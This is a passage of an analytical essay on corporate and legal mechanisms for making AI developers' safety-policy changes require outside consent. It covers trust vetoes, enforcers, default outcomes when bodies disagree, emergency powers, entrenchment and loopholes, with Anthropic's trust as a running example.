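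The approval rates used earlier illustrate the difference. Suppose a tenth of the harmful changes the board approves are so badly reasoned that no reasonable board could have approved them, and a protector with the narrow role catches all of these. A protector with the wide role judges every change independently, about as well as the board does.

| Protector's role | Needed changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
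|---|---|---|
| No protector | 80% | 40% |
| Narrow | 80% | 36% |
| Wide | 64% | 16% |

The narrow role blocks no needed changes here, but it stops few harmful ones. The wide role is better if β, the ratio of harm to benefit at stake introduced earlier, is above 0.8, as it probably is for changes that remove protection against a catastrophe.

The two roles also need different people. An auditor could fill the narrow role, because it mostly involves checking the board's process. The wide role needs someone who can judge how dangerous a model is and is willing to defend a refusal. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* considers whether protectors will now ask courts more often to approve their vetoes. Court approval might reassure a nervous protector, but a judge would be poorly placed to assess a threshold for biological risk.

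### Who can enforce a purpose trust

If the trustees of an ordinary trust misuse their powers, the beneficiaries can sue. A purpose trust may have no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to sue. Delaware lets the trust's terms appoint an "enforcer", and its Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody is willing and able to serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and also applies to older trusts, allows the terms to give one person the exclusive right to sue. It also makes enforcers fiduciaries unless the terms provide otherwise.

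Anthropic's trust agreement authorises two kinds of enforcer: the company itself, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This is according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust.

These are largely the parties that the trust is supposed to check. Suppose the trustees had a veto and approved a reckless loosening of the safety policy. The company would have proposed the change and the stockholders might profit from it, so neither would have much reason to sue. But if the trustees refused a profitable change, both could have a reason to sue. They could argue that the trustees had failed to balance the public benefit with stockholders' financial interests, as the trust's purpose requires. Trustees who worried about lawsuits would therefore be safer approving changes than refusing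 them.

There are some protections against this. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the company would be unlikely to sue the trustees unless some of those directors agreed. An enforcer with fiduciary duties should not sue just to raise the share price, although the trust's terms could remove those duties. Some stockholders may also care enough about safety to sue trustees who were too lenient. Someone does need the power to stop trustees who pursue projects of their own.

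Members of the public would struggle to bring a case. Under Delaware's default rule, a person can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if their interest in the trust's purpose is more than "a general public interest". Because a catastrophe could harm everyone, most people's interest in preventing one might not qualify.

A developer could fill the gap by naming an additional enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a university or a charity, and paying its legal costs in advance. That enforcer's right to sue should probably not be exclusive, because if the institution were captured, nobody else could sue. By default, every serving enforcer must also consent to, or at least not object to, certain changes the parties agree to make to the trust, so an independent enforcer would gain a modest veto.

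### How a trust can bind a company

A trust governs only its own property and powers. In October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust held one Class T share in Anthropic, according to loops. The trust's agreement can govern how the trustees use that share, but it can't by itself invalidate a safety policy that Anthropic's board adopts. The model clause above would be nearly as weak if it appeared only in the safety policy, because the company would be making a promise to itself. A veto binds the company only through shares, its charter or a contract.

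The Anthropic trust's share lets it elect directors, which gives it indirect influence over policy. Trust law also allows a check on how trustees vote their shares, such as the X Trusts' requirement that the protectors consent. A similar rule at Anthropic could require an outsider's consent before the trustees removed a director, but it would constrain the trustees and not the board.

A charter term could constrain the board directly. Anthropic could add safety policy changes to what it calls the "protective provisions" of its Class T share, and require the trust's consent to those changes instead of only notice.

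A contract would be quicker to arrange. Morley and colleagues describe one that lets the trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company can withhold some things, such as confidential customer information. Anthropic could promise in another contract not to change its safety policy without the trustees' consent. Since 2024, Delaware's corporate law has expressly allowed a company to make such a promise to a stockholder.

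As a party to the contract, the trust could sue if the company broke it. But courts often award money for a broken contract, and a trust would find it hard to show a large loss if its share gives it at most a very small financial claim. The contract should say that a court may order the company to restore the old policy and stop relying on the new one. A charter term seems better for the veto itself, because the board can't normally change the charter without a stockholder vote. A contract could then cover details such as briefings, alternates and legal costs.

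## What happens when the bodies cannot agree

A contract or charter term can make a veto binding, but it also has to set the policy that applies if the bodies fail to agree. This default, called the reversion point, affects the result even when they reach a deal, because each body compares every proposal with it.

### The setter model and Oregon's school budgets

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the standard model of this effect in 1979, and researchers have tested it mainly on school budgets. Officials, called the "setter", propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending falls to a default level fixed in advance. The officials want to spend as much as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority will prefer to the default.

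Suppose the decisive voter wants to spend $800 per student and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a failed vote means spending $700, she will accept any budget up to $900, but if it means spending $300, she will accept up to $1,300. Officials therefore gain from a default that they too would hate, because the voter hates it and only they can offer her an alternative.

In Oregon, the state constitution determined each district's default budget, which was often too low to run the schools. Some districts closed their schools for months after failed votes. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts' budgets for 1971–72 and estimated that the threat of closure took effect when voters believed the default was below $211 per student. Officials in districts just below that level proposed budgets about 14% higher than those in districts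 just above it. The 14% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 25%.

Voters also acted as if state aid didn't exist, though it averaged $229 per student and would have arrived even after a failed vote. If they had known about it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. A board might similarly gain by exaggerating to its trustees how bad a deadlock would be.

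A later change in Oregon's rules provides a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

Officials don't always use this advantage fully. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that large Oregon districts used low defaults to get more money than voters wanted. But in a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that small districts proposed budgets closer to what the typical voter wanted.

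### Defaults on the strictness line

In the earlier example, the board wants a strictness of 4, the trust wants 6 and the evaluator wants 8. All three must consent to a change, and the existing policy has a strictness of 9.

| If the bodies fail to agree | Default | Result if the board proposes | Result if the evaluator proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy continues | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Stricter rule takes over | 10 | 6 | 8 |
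| Policy lapses | 0 | 4 | Just under 8 |
| Policy moves to the evaluator's ideal | 8 | 8 (nothing passes) | 8 (nothing passes) |

When the board proposes, a default of 10 leads to a looser policy than a default of 9 because the evaluator is more eager to avoid 10. A stricter existing policy led to a looser outcome for the same reason. If the policy lapses to 0, failure to agree leaves it 8 points from the evaluator's ideal, so the evaluator readily accepts 4.

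The evaluator has the most power when the default is the policy it prefers most, because it can then reject every proposal. The policy would move from 9 to 8 without anyone agreeing to the change.

A harsher default also makes the right to propose more valuable. When the default is 8, the result is the same whether the board or the evaluator makes the proposal. The two results differ by 1 point when the default is 9, by 2 points when it is 10, and by almost 4 points when the policy lapses.

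These results assume that the proposer can make a single final offer. If the evaluator can hold out for a better one, the board's own dislike of the default also matters. If the two bargain until each gains equally compared with the default, they settle on 8 whether the default is 9 or 10, because each gains 1 point in the first case and 2 in the second. If the policy would lapse to 0, they settle on 4, where each gains 4 points. A lapse therefore hurts the evaluator under either assumption, but a stricter default hurts it only if the board can refuse to bargain.

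Oregon's officials mostly behaved as if their offers were final, although they could hold several votes a year. Voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts. Officials resubmitted the same budget in 16 of these and proposed a slightly larger one in three others, and every district eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that later votes may have drawn more people who feared a school closure. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second vote, when more women with school-age children voted. A trust might likewise reject an amendment in March and accept the same text in May, just because the deadline was closer.

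### Choosing a default

A consent rule could use any of five defaults, which differ in who gains from delay and how well they work when a new danger appears.

| Default | Who gains from delay | If a new risk makes the old policy unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy continues | Whoever prefers the old text | Outdated rules stay in force |
| Policy expires | Usually the developer | No safeguards are required against old or new risks |
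| Stricter interim rule | A body that wants a stricter policy | Safeguards rise, perhaps in the wrong places |
| Frozen deployment | Rivals, and anyone who wants a pause | New models wait, but released ones stay in use |
| Referral to an arbiter | Whoever the arbiter is likely to favour | The arbiter can order a suitable rule once it knows the facts |

Keeping the old policy in force until the bodies agree works well when the board wants to loosen the policy, because the board then has to persuade the other bodies. But it rewards the developer for stalling when the other bodies want to tighten the policy. If a model developed a dangerous capability that the policy doesn't cover, the developer could spend a year discussing a new threshold while it kept releasing models under the old text.

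An expiry date forces everyone to review obsolete rules, but it gives the board most of the bargaining power. California's SB 53 would still require a large developer to publish and follow a framework, but even if that requirement raised the default from 0 to 2, the board would get its ideal of 4. It would be safer for permissions to expire instead of safeguards. For example, the policy could authorise new releases for two years at a time, after which the developer would need a new agreement to continue.

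A stricter interim rule can let one body tighten the policy alone, though it seems a natural choice for a dangerous technology. If the existing policy has a strictness of 6 and a deadlock raises it to 8, an evaluator that wants 8 can get it by rejecting whatever the board proposes. The board could avoid this only by proposing nothing, so it might stop proposing even useful corrections. The interim rule should therefore apply only to the risk in dispute and end after perhaps 90 days. It would also be hard to write, because its drafters would have to choose the extra safeguards before they knew what the new risk was.

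Freezing deployment puts the most pressure on the developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. If a freeze on new models cut that by a tenth, the company would lose about $18 million for each day of disagreement. This would make the developer take objections seriously, but it would also let a body extract much larger concessions by withholding consent. A freeze could also delay a fix for a dangerous model already in use, so it should exempt releases that only reduce risk.

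An arbiter could settle the dispute, as a German conciliation board does for a works council. If everyone knows that the arbiter wants a strictness of 6, the board will accept nothing stricter than 6 and the evaluator nothing looser, so the policy will end up at 6. The vetoes then hardly matter, and whoever chooses the arbiter in effect chooses the policy. An arbiter who tends to pick a midpoint between the two proposals also encourages both sides to exaggerate. The rule could reduce this problem by making the arbiter choose one side's final proposal unchanged, since the more reasonable proposal would usually win.

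The best default probably depends on whether the proposed change would loosen the policy or respond to a new danger. If the bodies disagree about loosening it, the old policy should continue. If they disagree about a new danger, an arbiter seems better, provided it receives the same briefings as the trustees and has to decide within a couple of weeks. The arbiter could also decide which kind of dispute it is, since the developer would have a reason to call every change a loosening so that the old policy stays in place.

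### Tie-breaks that companies already have

Existing corporate tie-breaks mostly settle splits within one body, so they don't help much when a board and a trust disagree. According to loops, Anthropic's charter in October had the chief executive break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Owning stock would probably not count as a conflict, because the other stockholders share that interest. While a board seat was empty, the chief executive could therefore have proposed a change to the safety policy and then broken a tied vote in its favor.

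It's unclear whether this casting vote survived the listing, because Loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before then. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the voting rights of the special classes of stock and doesn't mention a casting vote, but this proves little because a casting vote belongs to a director, not a share. The cover also describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members". This counts all seats, including empty ones, so a vacancy could still produce a tie. Without a casting vote, a tied amendment would fail and the old policy would continue.

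The founders' tie-break took effect with the listing. If the founders disagree, the votes of their special share are divided in the same proportion as the publicly traded Class A votes, so Class A holders decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a board candidate, 60% of the founders' special votes also go to that candidate, who therefore gets 60% of all votes.

However, the founders are large Class A holders themselves. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own about 10% of the company. Their part of the Class A vote is larger, because the shares of partners such as Amazon and Google generally carry no votes. This tie-break can affect the election of three directors, but shareholders don't vote on changes to the safety policy.

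The employees' vote on one of the trust's directors also dates from the listing. It is the only one of these tie-breaks that settles a dispute between two bodies (the trust and the board's nominating committee), and it applies to a board seat, not a policy.

Delaware law provides a last resort that the listing did not affect. Any stockholder can ask the state's Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian if the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable harm and the stockholders can't end the division. The court can also appoint one if the stockholders are too divided to elect new directors. In 2015, it ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree on how to run it, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order.

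A custodian would be unlikely to settle a dispute over a safety policy. If the directors approve an amendment and a trust refuses it, there is no deadlock among the directors for a custodian to break, and the consent rule is working as intended. If Anthropic's own directors were deadlocked, the trust could usually end the deadlock by filling a vacancy or replacing a director. A custodian is also normally meant to keep the business running, which could make one too willing to approve a release.

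### Emergency changes

Anthropic doesn't need an emergency procedure now, because its Board can change the safety policy in a day. It would need one under a consent rule, since a trustee might be ill or unreachable when a new danger appeared. The trustees also could not manage the emergency themselves. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy.

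The simplest procedure would let the board change the policy on its own for 30 days, after which the old text would return unless the other bodies had ratified the change. Tightening the policy in an emergency carries little risk, because the developer can remove the extra safeguards later. Loosening it in an emergency is sometimes justified too, for instance if a safeguard stops engineers from using a model to repair a flaw that attackers are exploiting. But restoring the old text can't undo everything done in the meantime. If the developer published a model's weights during those 30 days, anyone could keep a copy. The board's emergency power should therefore exclude steps it can't reverse.

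Temporary powers can also become permanent through repeated renewal. Brazil's 1988 constitution let the president issue provisional measures with the force of law, which lapsed after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Presidents kept reissuing them, in some cases dozens of times. A 2001 amendment extended the period to 60 days, allowed one renewal, and banned the president from reissuing a rejected or expired measure in the same legislative session.

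Repeated emergencies would also change what the other bodies are willing to accept. Suppose the old policy is at 9, and the board can loosen it to 4 for 30 days at a time with gaps of only 10 days. The policy is then at 4 for three quarters of the time, and is on average 3.25 points from the evaluator's ideal of 8. To end this arrangement, the evaluator would accept a permanent policy as low as 4.75, rather than the 7 it would otherwise insist on. Every body would have formally agreed to the change, even though the emergency power had removed most of the protection the evaluator's veto provided.

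A limit of 60 emergency days a year would reduce this effect considerably. The evaluator would be about 1.5 points from its ideal on average, and the board could get no lower than about 6.5. A limit on days is also easier to enforce than a definition of an emergency, which a developer can broaden. Anthropic did this when it extended its old escape clause to cover competition from a less careful rival.

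## Who can change the consent rule itself

Like every other part of a consent rule, a limit on emergency days protects a safety policy only while the limit is in force. Suppose a policy requires the trust's consent to any amendment, but the board can change that requirement without the trust's consent. The board can then delete the requirement first and loosen the policy afterward. In the earlier example, an interested party needed 10 units of resources to win over the board and 6 to win over the trust. If the board can delete the requirement, the party needs only 10 units instead of 16 to get the policy loosened, as if the trust had no veto.

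Double entrenchment closes this gap by applying the consent rule to changes to the rule itself as well as to the policy. Removing the trust's veto would then need the trust's consent.

### Double entrenchment in New South Wales

Courts tested this device in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*, a dispute over an Australian state's upper house. Queensland's Labor government had abolished its own upper house in 1922 after appointing enough new members to vote for abolition. To prevent a repeat in New South Wales, a conservative government passed a law in 1929 requiring voters' approval at a referendum for any bill to abolish the state's Legislative Council. The law required the same approval for its own repeal.

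Labor won the next election under Jack Lang. Both houses then passed two bills, one repealing the referendum requirement and the other abolishing the Council, and Lang's government planned to send them for royal assent without a referendum. Two members of the Council, including Arthur Trethowan, sued to stop the government. They won in the state's Supreme Court, then by three votes to two in the High Court of Australia in 1931, and finally in the Privy Council in 1932. Voters rejected abolition in a referendum in 1961.

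The judges relied on both the 1929 law and a British statute of 1865, which let colonial legislatures change their constitutions only in the "manner and form" that existing law required. The state's parliament could not repeal the British statute. Without it, Lang could have argued much more strongly that a parliament can always undo its own acts. Similarly, if a company's board passes a resolution and declares it unrepealable, a later board can probably still repeal it unless something above the board, such as the charter, prevents this.

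The 1929 parliament imposed the referendum requirement by an ordinary vote, without holding a referendum. A board that favours a consent rule today could likewise bind a later board that doesn't. Binding later boards is the purpose of such a rule, but it is also a good reason to try the rule for a year or two before entrenching it.

### Can a rule govern its own amendment?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a rule could lawfully be used to change itself. Suppose a rule allows changes only with the consent of the board, the trust and an evaluator, and all three agree to drop the evaluator. The new rule requires only two consents, but it gets its authority from the old rule, which always requires three. Ross argued that a conclusion that contradicts its premise cannot validly follow from it. In a 1969 paper, he avoided this contradiction by assuming an unwritten higher norm,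 under which people must obey the authority named in the existing rule until that authority names a successor.

H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, answered an earlier version of the argument in 1964. He thought the contradiction disappeared once the rules specified times. The old rule applies until people use it to adopt a new one, which applies from then on. Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), was willing to grant that self-amendment is contradictory but denied that this makes it unlawful, because law depends on what people accept and legal systems regularly amend their amendment rules. Denmark did so in 1953, lowering the share of the electorate that must approve an amendment from 45% to 40%.

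Hart's answer is enough for someone drafting a consent rule. It also suggests that a new version of the rule should apply only to changes proposed after it takes effect, preferably at least six months after. Otherwise the board could propose a single text that removed the evaluator's veto and loosened a threshold, then claim that loosening the threshold needed only two consents.

### Where a developer can put the rule

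Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company. The table shows roughly who could change a consent rule, and who could sue over a breach, depending on where a Delaware company might put the rule.

| Location | Who can change it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Board | Usually nobody, except an attorney general if the law requires the policy |
| Board resolution | Any later board | Stockholders, if directors breach their duties |
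| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board too | Stockholders |
| Charter | Board and stockholders together, plus any class of stock whose special rights would suffer | Stockholders, including a veto holder with a share |
| Contract | The parties | The parties |
| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Trustees, beneficiaries or enforcers |
| Statute | Legislature | Usually an attorney general |

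If a Delaware charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only the same larger vote can alter or repeal that requirement. Unlike the other company documents, the charter provides this double entrenchment automatically. For example, if a charter requires six of seven directors to approve any change to the safety policy, five directors could not lower the number to four, even with the support of most stockholders.

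Protecting a required number of votes does not necessarily protect a consent rule, because a consent rule names a particular body. A trust is better protected by a consent right attached to its own class of stock, such as Anthropic's Class T share. An ordinary charter amendment needs the approval of the board and a majority of the voting stock, and at Anthropic the founders' 50.1% would supply that majority. But Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so Anthropic's trust could refuse to give up its consent right.

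A merger can bypass this protection, because Delaware's courts don't treat a merger as a charter amendment, even if it eliminates a class's rights. Preferred stockholders of Warner Communications lost a case on this point in 1989. Avatex's preferred stockholders won a similar case in 1998, mainly because their charter gave them a vote on harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A developer's charter should include those words and also cover reincorporation in another state.

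A company has less freedom to limit its board's power by contract than in its charter. In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the investment bank Moelis could not, by contract, require its founder's advance approval for a wide range of board decisions, because the law puts the board in charge unless the charter provides otherwise. The legislature responded within months by allowing companies to make such promises to stockholders. The company must still get something in return, and the contract can't conflict with the charter or include a term that would be illegal there. The directors also still owe duties to the company, so a court could review their decision to sign.

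The 2024 provision doesn't cover an outside evaluator that owns no stock, though the evaluator could probably qualify by buying one share. The greater weakness is that the parties to a contract can cancel it. If a trust became too friendly with the board, the two could agree to end the trust's veto without telling anyone, so the contract should require public notice well before any change.

Trust agreements can change too. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is funded through a trust, and the parties to the trust agreement amended it in a deed published by the Oversight Board (2023). The deed deleted one section and updated the company's name from Facebook to Meta. It also records a commitment that Meta and any other contributors "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. Because that wording leaves a company a lot of room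 to depart from the decisions, a consent rule should state what the developer must do.

### How Anthropic's trust can be changed

If Anthropic gave its trustees a veto, anyone who could rewrite the trust's terms could remove the veto. Those terms have changed considerably since 2023, when Anthropic amended its charter to create the trust's Class T stock, as *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes.

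According to Morley and colleagues, the original design allowed three routes for amendments that could materially alter the trust or its rights. The trustees could approve an amendment with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, which the lawyers described as "a kind of failsafe". The same processes applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. This was sensible, because anyone who wanted to weaken the trust would otherwise have used the document with the lowest threshold.

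Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the third route on his site, AI Lab Watch. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, and he thought a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. He also argued that the mere threat of using this power could be enough to keep trustees from opposing stockholders. He could think of no good reason to keep the percentages secret unless they looked bad. But he did not object to every override, since someone might need to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

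He later obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and quoted the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on AI Lab Watch. Stockholders could meet the thresholds in either of two ways.

| Approval needed to modify the trust's charter terms | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
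| and other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Second way: all voting stock except the trust's | 75% | 85% |

Until November 2025, bare majorities of three groups were enough, although Anthropic had described the thresholds as "sufficiently large supermajorities". Such an amendment also needed the votes of 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, weakening it would have required the votes of at least two directors it had chosen. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the trust well against changes to the charter, but not against changes made through the trust agreement, which was still secret.

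That override was no longer in the charter by October 2026. Loops found only a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement. That would make legal sense, because Delaware gives each class a separate vote, which could block an override in the charter. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the trustees to vote their share as a supermajority of stockholders directed.

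Rijo reports that Anthropic published the trust agreement and a founders' agreement when it filed for its listing. This met Stein-Perlman's main demand. The Class T share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg, but the prospectus allows for the possibility that Class T stock disappears, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes it. Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Those provisions would be a weak substitute for a trustee's refusal, because they require directors to balance several interests.

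The listing has largely settled the worry about Amazon and Google, whose non-voting stakes Zinner gives as 14.6% and 13.4%. The founders are now the main concern. Suppose an override still needed 85% of the general vote. The founders' special share would supply 50.1 percentage points, so they would need the other 34.9 from Class A holders, or about 70% of the 49.9 points those holders have. Without the founders, all the Class A holders together could not reach even half of the general vote.

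The founders' special share therefore protects the trust from investors but leaves it more exposed to the founders. If the founders and employees can change the trust's terms together, as Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus may imply, outside investors have lost a say that the earlier charter gave them.

Someone should probably be able to override a trust, since a permanent veto held by a negligent body would be dangerous. The override would be safer if it took effect only a year after its public announcement. Stockholders could still use it to replace a failing trust, but it would be of little use for forcing through an amendment that management wanted this month.

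### Ways round a rule that nobody has changed

A developer can avoid a consent rule without changing it. The model clause given earlier guards against this by counting anything the current text forbids as a "change", and it should also count skipping anything the text requires. Someone independent of the board would then have to decide whether a disputed step is a change, but only the veto holders would decide whether to allow it.

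| Route | What the definition covers | What the classifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | A new reading that permits more than the old one | Past readings, kept in a log |
| Waiver | An exception for one model or one customer | Actual releases against the text |
| Redefined term | New wording that changes the result in any case | Old and new wording on the same set of cases |
| Softer document | Any commitment removed from a covered document, even if it reappears elsewhere | All the developer's safety documents together |
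| New members | Changes to the body's size, eligibility or voting rules | Those rules, but not the choice of members |

Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to catch, because nothing has to be written down. An executive might decide that "deployment" does not include giving a model to a few business customers. The developer should have to log such decisions, and the first logged interpretation of a term should stand until the veto holders approve a different one.

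When a term is redefined, the classifier could keep a list of past models and invented borderline cases and apply the old and new wordings to each. Anthropic's July 2026 rewording of its threshold for automated research explicitly excluded some cases. If the earlier wording covered even one of them, the rewording would count as a change and need consent, however reasonable it was.

A revised policy can keep the language of a commitment without binding the developer to it. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turned a security commitment into a recommendation to the whole industry. Under the proposed definition, this change would count as a deletion.

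The classifier needs to check every decision, not just those the developer thinks are important. Suppose a developer makes 200 decisions a year about how its policy applies, and ten of them actually change the policy. A classifier that catches 90% of changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other decisions would send the veto holders a manageable 19 or so decisions a year, nine of them real changes. But if the developer submitted only half of the real changes, the classifier would catch four or five of the ten.

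A classifier also gives an interested party somebody new to influence. In the earlier example, passing a change under three vetoes cost 19 units, 10 of them for the board. If the classifier's price were 2, the party could pay 12 for the board and the classifier together and have the change declared a clarification. The rule should therefore let any veto holder treat a step as a change without waiting for the classifier. The classifier would only settle disputes and would have to publish its reasons. An auditor appointed by the trust could do this job, since it mostly involves comparing texts and records.

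Neither the definition nor the classifier can stop members who favour the board from being lawfully appointed. Queensland's government openly used appointments this way, and Magnum achieved something similar at Ben & Jerry's with new eligibility rules. At Anthropic, a majority of the trustees can appoint new ones after notifying the board's nominating committee, and there is no term limit, according to Zinner. Three trustees who favour the board could therefore fill the other seats with people who also favour it. A partial remedy would be to let trustees vote on the consent rule only after a year in office, so that nobody could join the trust just to abolish its veto.

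### Whether strong vetoes last

Even a doubly entrenched veto can end if its holder agrees to give it up. In 1911, Britain's House of Lords voted to surrender its absolute veto over most laws after the government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones.

Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, asked which vetoes survive such pressure. In 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015, they found eight institutions that had a complete or nearly complete veto over ordinary laws. They rated how much each institution restricted governments, using six features other than the veto. For example, an upper house was rated more restrictive if it could dismiss the cabinet and less restrictive if it could be dissolved. Three of the six more restrictive institutions, in Belgium, Finland and Sweden, lost their veto or kept only a power to delay. The two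 less restrictive ones, in Australia and Germany, had no major reform.

With so few cases, this is weak evidence. If three of the eight had been chosen for reform at random, both Australia and Germany would have been left out about 36% of the time. The explanation for the exceptions is also incomplete. Ganghof and Eppner argue that the restrictive vetoes in Italy, Japan and the Netherlands lasted because the same parties usually controlled both chambers. But the parties in Belgium's two chambers matched even more closely, and Belgium still ended its upper house's veto in 1995.

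Separate evidence from the same study suggests that the ratings measured something real. Possible coalitions that controlled a restrictive veto institution were about 2.5 times as likely to form a government as similar coalitions that didn't, or 1.8 times after further statistical controls. Control of the Australian or German upper house made no detectable difference. Politicians apparently took the restrictive vetoes into account when they chose coalition partners. A developer's board might take more interest in who becomes a trustee once the trustees can block its plans.

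Entrenchment seems to offer only limited protection against this pressure. Ganghof and Eppner cite a study of 88 veto institutions in 38 democracies that found little evidence that vetoes last longer where constitutions are harder to amend. Finland's constitution was fairly hard to amend, and a third of its parliament could delay ordinary laws until after the next election. The parties abolished that power anyway, because everyone whose agreement they needed had come to want the reform.

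A developer could limit a veto to changes that loosen the policy and send disputes about new dangers to an arbiter. The board would then have fewer reasons to try to weaken or remove the veto. But the veto would still cover the changes the board most wanted to make, so it would still have to withstand the most important disputes.
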